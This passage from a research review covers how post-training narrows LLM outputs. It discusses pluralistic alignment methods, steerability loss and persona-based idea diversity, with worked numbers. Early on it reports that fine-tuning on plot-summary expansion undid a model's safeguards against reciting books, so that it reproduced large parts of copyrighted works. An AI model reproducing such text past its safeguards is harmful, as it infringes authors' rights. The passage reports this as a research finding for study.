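The training data are everything an author has published, which may be hard to license. Results were no better for authors with more text, and training and generation typically cost only $81 per author. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that such training shouldn't count as fair use under American copyright law when the output imitates the author, because the imitations compete with the author's own books.

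Fine-tuning can also undo the safeguards that stop a model from reciting books. Chakrabarty and colleagues found little overlap between their excerpts and the originals. But in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained models to expand plot summaries into full text, and the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Training only on Haruki Murakami's novels led models to reproduce passages by more than 30 other authors. A developer would therefore have to search the output for long runs of words from any published book, because checking only the fine-tuning books would miss most of the copying.

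## Training for many people's preferences and perspectives

A model fine-tuned on one author's books suits readers who like that author, but a general assistant has to serve readers who disagree with each other. RLHF usually fits one reward model to all of them. Work on pluralistic alignment addresses this mismatch by training or designing models to serve people whose values and preferences differ. Most of this work concerns opinions, so it is still uncertain how much it helps someone who wants more varied stories.

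### How a small majority takes over

Suppose 55% of raters prefer bear stories in a plain style, 45% prefer an ornate style, and the reference model writes each style half the time. The pooled comparisons give plain stories a reward 0.20 higher than ornate ones. RLHF's ideal solution amplifies majorities, as explained earlier, so at β = 0.05 the trained model would write plainly 98% of the time. At β = 0.01, it would write an ornate story about once in 500 million.

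The model that writes plainly 98% of the time gives a random user their preferred style 55% of the time. A model that copied the raters' split exactly would do slightly worse on a single request, at 50.5%, but it would help someone who asks for several stories. In a set of four, a fan of ornate prose would get at least one ornate story 91% of the time, compared with 7% from the trained model. A model that reliably wrote in whichever style the user named could satisfy everyone.

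In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show how a single reward model fails a minority of users. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with opposing tastes. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, those figures became 72% and 42%, which is worse than chance for the smaller group. They also prove that a group loses more as its share of the raters shrinks and as its tastes become more distinctive.

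### Three kinds of pluralism

Serving people who disagree can mean several things, and Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three:

- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.
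- Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a perspective on request, such as a value, a school of thought or a group's outlook.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does.

An Overton-pluralistic model would set out the case for each view if asked whether a bear in a children's story should be allowed to eat someone. A steerable model would argue as a strict grandparent if told to. A distributional model would say yes about as often as parents do if asked a hundred times.

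These aims can conflict, and post-training seems to harm the last of them. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion surveys with those of real populations, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions match. For Americans' answers, the distance rose from 0.37 for the base version of Llama 2 13B to 0.53 for its post-trained version, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. Even the base models were poor stand-ins for either the American or the Japanese public, since the distance between respondents in the two countries was only 0.26. The comparison covers all of post-training, not just RLHF, and Alpaca, a LLaMA model that had only SFT, also moved away from Americans' answers, from 0.38 to 0.41.

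A model can closely match a population's average preferences and still misrepresent every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other favouring an option. A model that swapped these two figures would still match the overall 50%. They therefore argue that anyone claiming pluralism has to specify whose preferences count and what the model should do with them.

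### Keeping disagreement in the reward

Chakraborty and colleagues replace the single reward model with several and train for whichever group is doing worst:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
2. Refit each reward model to its own raters, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. At each step of reinforcement learning, find the group with the lowest average reward and update the language model in that group's favour, with the usual KL penalty.

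In a test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced short, positive ones.

In the tests on Tülu 2 7B, GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's. Across three pairs of groups, the smaller group's win rate was 45% to 46% after training on a single reward with a ten-to-one imbalance between groups, and 56% to 60% with the new method. But the new method was trained on groups of equal size. A single reward trained on equal groups scored 52% to 54%, and with only 50 test prompts, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

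Whether protecting the worst-served group increases variety depends on how much readers like a compromise. Suppose one group prefers plain writing and the other ornate, and each values its favourite style at 1 and the other at 0. The best policy is then an even split between the two styles, however small one group is. But if both groups would value a middling style at 0.6, the model should write only in that style, because the split gives each group an average of only 0.5. The method also has to compare rewards across groups, and the Bradley–Terry model leaves each group's zero point arbitrary. A group could therefore look badly served only because its scores start lower.

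*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) keeps one reward model but has it estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. It uses the term "hidden context" for the missing information behind raters' disagreements, such as who the rater was. Suppose every reader gives story A a 5, while half give story B a 9 and half give it a 1. Both average 5. Against a story that everyone rates 7, A always loses and B wins half the time. Against a story that everyone rates 3, A always wins and B still wins only half the time. A reward model can fit this pattern if it estimates a spread of scores for each story, but not if it gives each story a single score.

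A developer still has to decide which end of each range to train on. Training on the low end avoids stories that some readers would hate, which makes sense for safety. It would also remove strange stories that a minority would love, so the high end may be better for fiction.

None of this helps if raters never see an answer they would prefer. Four stories sampled from the model that writes plainly 98% of the time would include an ornate one only 7% of the time, so fans of ornate prose could rarely vote for it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, argues that standard ways of collecting comparisons can't teach a model certain preferences. The researchers therefore built the Community Alignment dataset from comparisons among deliberately different answers. Varying the answers is probably the most useful of these ideas for creative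 work, because nearly every method based on preferences depends on which answers raters compare. For fiction, a developer could ask for candidates that differ in plot, tone and ending.

### Combining models of different communities

Modular Pluralism leaves the main model unchanged and pairs it with smaller models, each trained on text from a particular community. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes three modes, one for each kind of pluralism: the main model can summarize what the community models write, base its answer on one it picks, or combine their token probabilities.

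For a yes-or-no question, the last mode is a weighted average. If a community with 55% of the population answers yes 90% of the time, and one with 45% answers yes 20% of the time, the system should answer yes 58.5% of the time. This works less well for a story, because averaging at every token doesn't commit the system to one community's voice, so the style could drift mid-paragraph.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) reports improvements across many models and datasets. It acknowledges that the community models need extra computation, but argues that a few models with 7 billion parameters add little to the computation needed for a main model with hundreds of billions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the extra models by using RLHF to train one small model to present several perspectives. A more basic difficulty is that each community model has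 to represent its community well. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) calls this a strong assumption that is hard to test.

### When a model can no longer take the other side

A narrow default matters less if users can easily override it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training towards one point of view damages a model's ability to adopt another on request.

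The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question offers two actions, one for each side of a cultural dimension. The six dimensions, from the psychologist Geert Hofstede, concern hierarchy, individualism, uncertainty, competition, long-term thinking and indulgence. The researchers trained 12 copies of a model, one for each side of each dimension. They ran SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They then tested the models on new questions, including some about work and family, subjects left out of training entirely.

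The table gives the results for Llama, averaged over the 12 copies. The last column shows a further round of training, explained below.

| Share of test questions | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side with no instruction | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Followed instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognized which answer fitted each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

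The middle row counts a question only if the model took each side when told to. After SFT, the model almost always chose the trained side, regardless of the instruction. Its ability to follow the instruction fell just as much on work and family questions, so it had learned a general leaning rather than a set of answers.

DPO had a similar effect, though its size depended heavily on the KL penalty. By the end of training, GPT-4.1 mini could take either side on fewer than 25% of questions at β = 0.05, but on more than 80% at β = 2. Its default had moved almost completely to the trained side in both cases. A model can therefore have a strong default and still be able to take either side on most questions, although β = 2 is far above the usual range.

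The loss was much smaller when Llama answered in its own words. Another model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 meant full agreement with the requested view. When told to argue against its training, Llama scored 6.28 before SFT and 5.12 afterwards. This result is more relevant to fiction. A novelist who wants a character whose values differ from the assistant's would probably still get one, though perhaps a less convincing one.

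Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the model couldn't tell what the other side would choose, or could tell but didn't give that answer. Most failures to follow instructions came with a failure to recognize the matching answer. So they trained the 12 Llama copies further, only to recognize which action fits a stated principle, without telling them to adopt it. This restored the copies' ability to take either side and mostly kept their trained default.

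The recovery doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the problem. The recognition prompts closely resembled the test instructions, so some of the improvement may come from practice on a similar task. In one of the 12 copies, the default also fell to 35%, and in another, only 21% of the free-text answers were usable.

The researchers also tested RLHF with divided raters. At a very weak penalty (β = 0.001), the trained side won on 92% of questions when the raters were unanimous, 93% when they split 75–25 and 70% when they split 55–45. The set-up differs from the example of plain and ornate stories, so the 70% does not contradict it. Each training question had only one comparison, and the researchers created the 55–45 split by reversing the winner on 45% of them. The reward models learned very small reward gaps from these data and often gave the minority's side the higher reward. The test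 shows that a slight, noisy majority can move a model's default, but it does not show what happens when 55% of raters agree on every question.

### Choosing the mix of views

To control the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose that a developer choose how often each view should appear. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model) − λ × KL(shares of views ‖ target shares)

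where λ sets how strongly training enforces the target. At the optimum,

share of a view ∝ (share under RLHF)^(β/(β+λ)) × (target share)^(λ/(β+λ))

In the bear story example, RLHF at β = 0.05 gives 98% plain stories. With a target of 55%, λ = 0.05 would lower this to 89%, and λ = 0.45 would lower it to 64%.

The researchers also prove that the target changes only how often each view appears. Within a view, every answer keeps the relative probability that RLHF gave it. If RLHF has trained the model to keep writing one ornate story about a bear and a lighthouse, the new objective will make the model write that same story more often.

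The practical version, stance-distribution matching, samples answers during training and has a language model place each one on the seven-point scale. Answers on the overrepresented side get lower rewards, and those on the underrepresented side get higher ones. In two trial runs, a reward model pushed Llama towards one side of one dimension while stance-distribution matching pushed it towards a target distribution on another. The share of answers on the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% in one run and from 82% to 91% in the other. On the second dimension, the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67.

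So a developer can train for a reward and a mix of views at the same time, though the mix was well short of its target. The method also pools stances across all relevant prompts. A model could meet the target by always taking one side on trips and the other on careers, so someone who asked the same question ten times would get the same stance every time.

### Examples that fit together

Steering a model toward a perspective usually requires a good description of it. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) generate one from the model's own knowledge in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They take a list of survey questions and a group, such as Nigerians or Republicans, and have a base model search for the set of answers in which each answer is easiest to predict from the others. They then put these questions and answers in the prompt of an assistant, which responds on the group's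 behalf. The method needs no further training or human labels.

With Llama 3.1 70B, these examples worked about as well as real survey answers. The assistant predicted the most common answer of a country's respondents 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from the survey itself. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. When the researchers made the examples less consistent with each other but equally accurate, both scores fell by about eight points, which is good evidence that consistency itself matters.

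The method did worst for groups that are probably rare in the training text. For Nigeria, the researchers supplied real answers to four questions on which the model was least certain, and accuracy rose by about 33 points to 70%. With real answers to four random questions, accuracy was only 42%. The result comes from a single search setting, so the exact gain is uncertain.

An answer counts as correct here if it is the group's most common one. A model that scored 100% could still leave out every Nigerian who disagrees with most Nigerians. A single reward has the same problem on a larger scale. Searching for consistent answers may also make a group seem more uniform than it is, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined perspectives can reduce people to stereotypes. Fiction rarely needs a typical Nigerian or Republican, which is what a writer would get by using the method to create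 a character.

### Varied opinions and varied ideas

Evidence about the values that stories express is little help in judging how varied their ideas are, unless someone also measures the ideas. Two stories about bears can have the same plot even if they take opposite views of hunting, and fifty stories with unrelated plots can all praise the same virtue.

Few of these studies tested creative writing. Sorensen and colleagues used opinion surveys and a personality questionnaire. Dierking and colleagues measured choices and short statements of opinion. Mahbub and colleagues tested survey answers, preferences for styles of reply, and responses to political questions. Chakraborty and colleagues came closer to creative writing by using film reviews, but measured only sentiment and length. None of these studies counted distinct plots or asked readers to rate stories.

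Two methods covered earlier are partial exceptions. Researchers counted distinct valid answers when testing Spectrum Tuning, and Slocum and colleagues looked at stories after changing the KL penalty.

Jo tested the connection most directly, by training a small Llama model to match human answers and then asking it for stories and jokes. Jo trained one version on data from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books (49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers). The model's answers to new questions became somewhat closer to people's. But about a third of its stories broke off early, and more of them than before were about a girl in a village. Its jokes became more varied, though they usually stopped before the punchline. A version trained on opinion surveys wrote stories and jokes no differently from the original model.

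The short answers in the *Family Feud* data probably caused the damage by teaching the model to stop early. The study relied on an informal reading of 100 responses to each of two prompts, one for stories and one for jokes, which is too little evidence to settle the question. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that matches the spread of human opinion will also write more varied fiction. A better test would train a model on a range of values, have it write complete stories, and count the different plots both within each value and across all of them.

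### Views that should not appear in proportion

A model that matches a population repeats its prejudices as often as people express them. Presenting every view can create false balance by treating a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. Protecting the worst-served group is also a problem if that group wants output that abuses another group.

Sorensen and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest limiting a distributional model to reasonable answers and stating how much support each view has, although they note that language models are bad at conveying certainty. They also think each kind of pluralism suits only some uses. Matching a population may help in creative work or the study of culture, but a customer-support assistant should behave predictably. The Community Alignment researchers also don't recommend steering a model to "any and all preferences". They see the ability to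 represent different preferences as an intermediate step, after which a developer can still set limits.

Stance-distribution matching is another way to address this, because the target distribution doesn't have to match any population's views. A developer can give a harmful view no share and choose the shares of the other views.

These replies answer the objection for harmful views, but someone still has to decide what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support, which is sensible for political questions. In fiction, the same rule would exclude a story that only 2% of readers would love, and those readers may be the ones who most need an alternative to the usual assistant. For creative work, it makes more sense to filter out harmful or poor-quality writing, regardless of popularity.

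## Using many personas to widen a model's ideas

A persona for brainstorming can be quite unlike any real person, as long as it leads the model to good ideas it wouldn't otherwise have produced. It doesn't have to match anyone's opinions, unlike a persona that stands in for a group of voters. There are three main ways to use personas: a user can put a different one in each prompt, a developer can use them to vary the training data, or several personas can discuss a problem before the model answers.

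### Why a different speaker might reach different ideas

Each person knows only a small part of what people know collectively. Asked for a new fitness product, a birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows migration routes, while a software engineer might suggest a workout game. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) argues that language models lose this division of knowledge. A model learns from millions of people but pools what they know into one set of probabilities, so every new chat starts from the same place unless the prompt changes it, for example by assigning a persona.

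On this account, a model doesn't gain a person's talent by adopting their persona, so how creative Elon Musk is doesn't matter. Deng and colleagues predict that personas of randomly chosen ordinary people will work better than those of famous innovators, because texts often mention the innovators together and their names may therefore lead the model to similar ideas.

Personas can also narrow the ideas within a chat, because the description stays in the prompt. A birdwatcher's ten ideas may all involve birds. In experiments with GPT-4o, Deng and colleagues found that ordinary personas made separate chats differ more but made the ideas within each chat more alike. To counter this, they had the model write short titles first, revise them to be more different, and then expand them into full ideas. Combining this method with personas gave the most varied ideas, more varied than those of people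 doing the same task.

The ideas were compared by meaning because embedding similarity was misleading. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71.

### Selecting and evolving personas

In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a carefully chosen set of personas works better than a random one. They started with 997 descriptions of synthetic people and used an embedding model to measure the distances between them. Each method then supplied five personas.

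Their selection method, called dispersion, finds the five personas whose closest pair is as far apart as possible:

1. List every pair of personas, from the most distant to the least.
2. Link the pairs one at a time in that order.
3. Stop when five personas are all linked to each other.

The remaining unlinked pairs are no farther apart than the last pair linked, so no other set of five can do better. Another method, coverage, picks five personas so that 90% of the pool is close to at least one of them. These personas represent the pool better, but their ideas were about as varied as those from random personas.

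The evolutionary method creates new personas before selecting any:

1. Score each persona on its distance from its nearest neighbour and on how crowded its surroundings are.
2. Draw five personas at random, and choose as parents the one furthest from its neighbour and the one in the emptiest area. Repeat until the parents make up 5% of the pool.
3. Give a language model written feedback on each parent's scores and have it rewrite the description.
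4. Keep a valid rewrite if it clearly beats its parent on both scores, or if it ranks in the best quarter of the pool on both.
5. Remove near-duplicates among the new personas, add the rest to the pool and start again.

A retired teacher who gardens might become one who breeds carnivorous plants on an oil rig. The pool grew to 1,869 personas, and the final five were then selected from it by dispersion. Neither procedure uses the model's ideas, so a developer can reuse the same personas for any task.

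Moon and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B list alternative uses for seven everyday objects. Every method produced 25 uses per object across five separate answers, so using personas did not yield more ideas. In the table, diversity measures how large a region the ideas' embeddings cover, and originality measures how far the ideas are from common uses. People sorted the uses into categories, and a language model rated usefulness from 1 to 5.

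| Prompt | Diversity | Originality | Categories per valid use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.42 | 10.8 | 0.29 | 4.30 |
| Random personas | 1.54 | 11.9 | 0.33 | 4.28 |
| Dispersed personas | 1.96 | 12.0 | 0.36 | 4.23 |
| Evolved personas | 2.53 | 13.6 | 0.43 | 4.08 |
| Creativity prompt | 5.15 | 17.2 | 0.50 | 3.38 |
| Creativity prompt with evolved personas | 6.11 | 17.7 | 0.58 | 3.38 |

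Random personas raised diversity by 8.7% and originality by 10.2%, with almost no loss of usefulness. Evolved personas raised them by 78.8% and 26.1%. The size of the gain depends heavily on the measure. Measured by mean embedding distance, evolved personas increased variety by only 14%, and dispersed personas did no better than random ones.

The count of categories is easier to interpret. Human answers, which the researchers had for three of the objects, averaged 0.74 categories per valid use. The plain request gave 0.28 and the evolved personas gave 0.41, so the personas closed a little over a quarter of the gap. By mean embedding distance, the human answers were less varied than the plain model's, which is another reason not to rely on that measure alone.

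The creativity prompt, which defined a creative use and mentioned no persona, increased diversity far more than the evolved personas did, though the ideas were less useful. Adding evolved personas to that prompt raised diversity by another 18.6% with no further loss of usefulness. Personas therefore seem more valuable when added to a good prompt than when used in place of one.

A control test also shows that more diverse answers don't prove the model drew on what a particular kind of person knows. Moon and colleagues replaced the content words in some persona descriptions with invented words. These meaningless personas scored 3.14 for diversity, higher than the evolved ones, even after the researchers deleted any invented words from the answers. However, only 69% of the resulting uses were valid, compared with 98.5% for evolved personas.

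The measured loss of quality was larger on five open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. Average similarity between answers fell from 0.95 with the plain request to 0.86 with random personas and 0.80 with evolved ones, but a language model's quality ratings also fell, from 4.84 out of 5 to 4.43 and 3.48. These ratings matched human ones poorly, so the true loss is uncertain. Even so, a user should read the answers before assuming that evolved personas barely reduce quality.

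### Personas in the training data

The descriptions in Moon and colleagues' pool came from PersonaHub, a collection of a billion synthetic personas intended mainly for varying training data. A developer who wants a thousand story ideas adds a different persona to the prompt for each one, then trains another model on the results. Springer and colleagues found that models trained on more topics wrote more varied stories, which is a good reason to expect this to help. But if one model writes every example, the model trained on them may still copy its style and most common plots.

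PERSONA, a dataset that Louis Castricato and colleagues released in 2024, varies the raters instead. It contains 1,586 simulated users built from American census data, and a language model chooses between answers for each user. Developers can use these choices to test whether an assistant adapts to different people. Murthy and colleagues found that models playing 150 people failed to reproduce human differences, so the simulated users may be less varied than real ones. Pooling their choices into one reward model would again favor the majority's taste.

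### Training one model to change its approach

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, trained a single model to use several personas when giving advice. They use "persona" for the approach a reply takes, and distinguish five:

- The Healer offers support.
- The Stoic challenges the person constructively.
- The Technician gives practical instructions.
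- The Enabler comforts people without helping them think for themselves.
- The Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward.

Kumar and colleagues compared replies to 1,280 situations described on Reddit. Between 91% and 99.8% of the replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the Healer approach, compared with 46% of the human replies. The researchers call this reliance on one approach "persona collapse". In Olmo 3, the share of Healer replies rose from 27% in the base model to 70% after SFT and 78% after DPO, then fell to 74% in the finished model.

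Training on human replies restored the variety but made the advice worse. The effective number of personas rose from 2.3 to at least 4.1, about the human level. But in situations where the human had replied as a Stoic, the trained models replied as Doomers 57% to 68% of the time. Experienced advice-givers ranked these models above the original only about a quarter of the time.

A different training method worked better. For each situation, the original model wrote three ordinary replies and three with guidance based on the human's approach. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the reply whose approach was closest to the human's, then used reinforcement learning to improve quality. The model's rate of choosing the intended persona rose from 31% to 45%, averaged over the three constructive personas.

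Raters preferred this model's advice to the original's 56% of the time when judging longer-term help, and about half the time when judging what the person would want immediately. They also found the advice slightly more harmful, although the model judges had predicted less harm. The study shows that one model can learn to vary its approach. It doesn't show that the model has more ideas, since a Healer and a Technician could suggest the same plan, and plans could also differ quite a lot between two Stoics.

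A developer could also train a separate copy of a model for each character, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did for thirty authors. The copies wrote in distinct voices, but the study did not establish whether they would also produce different plots.

### When personas add voices but no ideas

Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that personas that share the same values and differ only in tone may reinforce what a user already believes. Similarly, in fiction, a pirate and an accountant can narrate in different voices but tell the same story about a bear looking for honey.

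Stereotypes are another risk, especially if a persona is little more than a nationality and a job. Ghosh and colleagues cite a test that compared four models with survey answers from Egypt and the United States. The models did worst when playing women, younger people, and people with less education or lower social status.

More specific personas can converge too. Shi and Haupt had models simulate the views of 277 professional philosophers, and the simulated philosophers agreed on questions that divide the real ones.

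Distances between persona descriptions are therefore only a rough guide to how much the personas' answers will differ. Across 14 of Moon and colleagues' persona sets, the correlation between the spread of the personas and the spread of the answers was 0.40 for alternative uses and 0.55 for open-ended requests. The estimate for alternative uses was so uncertain that the true correlation could be zero.

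### Discussion and independent answers

In 2024, Li-Chun Lu and colleagues had several role-playing models discuss creative tasks in three phases. Ghosh and colleagues report that the discussion improved originality on all four benchmarks. They also report that a single model cycling through the personas did worse, which suggests that the exchange itself helped.

The fairest test of whether discussion between personas adds variety would match the number of replies. Four personas discussing a bear story for three rounds produce 12 replies, which should be compared with 12 independent replies, three from each persona. The comparison with a single model that switches personas doesn't show whether discussion helps. Discussion could reduce variety, because once one persona suggests a plot about honey, all the others have it in their context. It is probably safer to collect independent ideas first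 and then use discussion to improve them.

Moon and colleagues compared equal numbers of final answers from evolved personas with and without a prompt adapted from a debate method, which combines two ways of reasoning. With the prompt, the answers were more alike (average similarity of 0.90, versus 0.80 without it) but were rated higher for quality (4.86 versus 3.48). The debate was between ways of reasoning rather than characters, so the results are only weak evidence about persona discussions.

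Merging several replies into one can also lose what the personas contributed. The method in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* creates six personas for each health dilemma, has each write a reply, and summarizes the replies. Coverage of the relevant values rose in five of seven models (from 32% to 44% in Qwen2.5 7B, for example) but fell from 39% to 30% in Gemma 7B and from 27% to 21% in ChatGPT.

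### Showing several voices to the user

Ghosh and colleagues propose keeping each persona's reply separate. Their mock-up shows a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher answering at the same time, with controls for the number of personas and how much they differ. They argue that a single polished answer gives people little reason to look further, while several answers require them to compare and judge. They suggest that three to five personas may be manageable, based on video games in which a player controls a small party.

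Designers would also have to decide who chooses the personas, whether the set changes during a conversation, and whether one voice is more prominent. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that reading more answers takes effort, that users may learn to ignore a Skeptic who always objects, and that several voices that agree can influence people more than a single voice.

The proposal comes from a literature review, and the researchers haven't tested the interface with users. For brainstorming, the roles may need to change, because a Skeptic and an Optimist mainly react differently to the same idea, while a birdwatcher and an engineer are more likely to start from different ideas.

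### Testing whether a persona set adds ideas

Someone considering a persona set can test it before using it widely:

1. Choose several prompts from the intended use, and collect the same number of answers per prompt, perhaps 50, for each method. Compare the persona set with the plain prompt, a creativity prompt, random personas and verbalized sampling.
2. Discard answers that fail a minimum standard, without replacing them.
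3. Reduce each remaining answer to one neutral sentence, so that accents and catchphrases disappear. Hide which method produced it.
4. Have people group the sentences that express the same idea, and count the groups for each method.
5. Count the ideas that appear only with the persona set. Then remove one persona at a time to see which of them contribute any.
6. Repeat the test with fresh answers, because a rare idea may have appeared by luck.

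Suppose 50 plain answers contain 12 good bear plots and 50 persona answers contain 15. If 11 of the 15 also appear in the plain answers, the personas have added only four plots. A larger plain sample might also have included those four, so it is worth drawing another 50 plain answers to check.

A set of human answers shows how much variety is still missing. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, use the ratio

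(1 − average similarity of model answers) / (1 − average similarity of human answers)

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. If the average similarities are 0.9 for the model and 0.8 for people, the ratio is (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored below 1 on short stories, advertising slogans and alternative uses. Mixing 32 personality profiles could bring models closer to the human level. The ratio doesn't measure quality, so the answers need to pass the minimum standard first.
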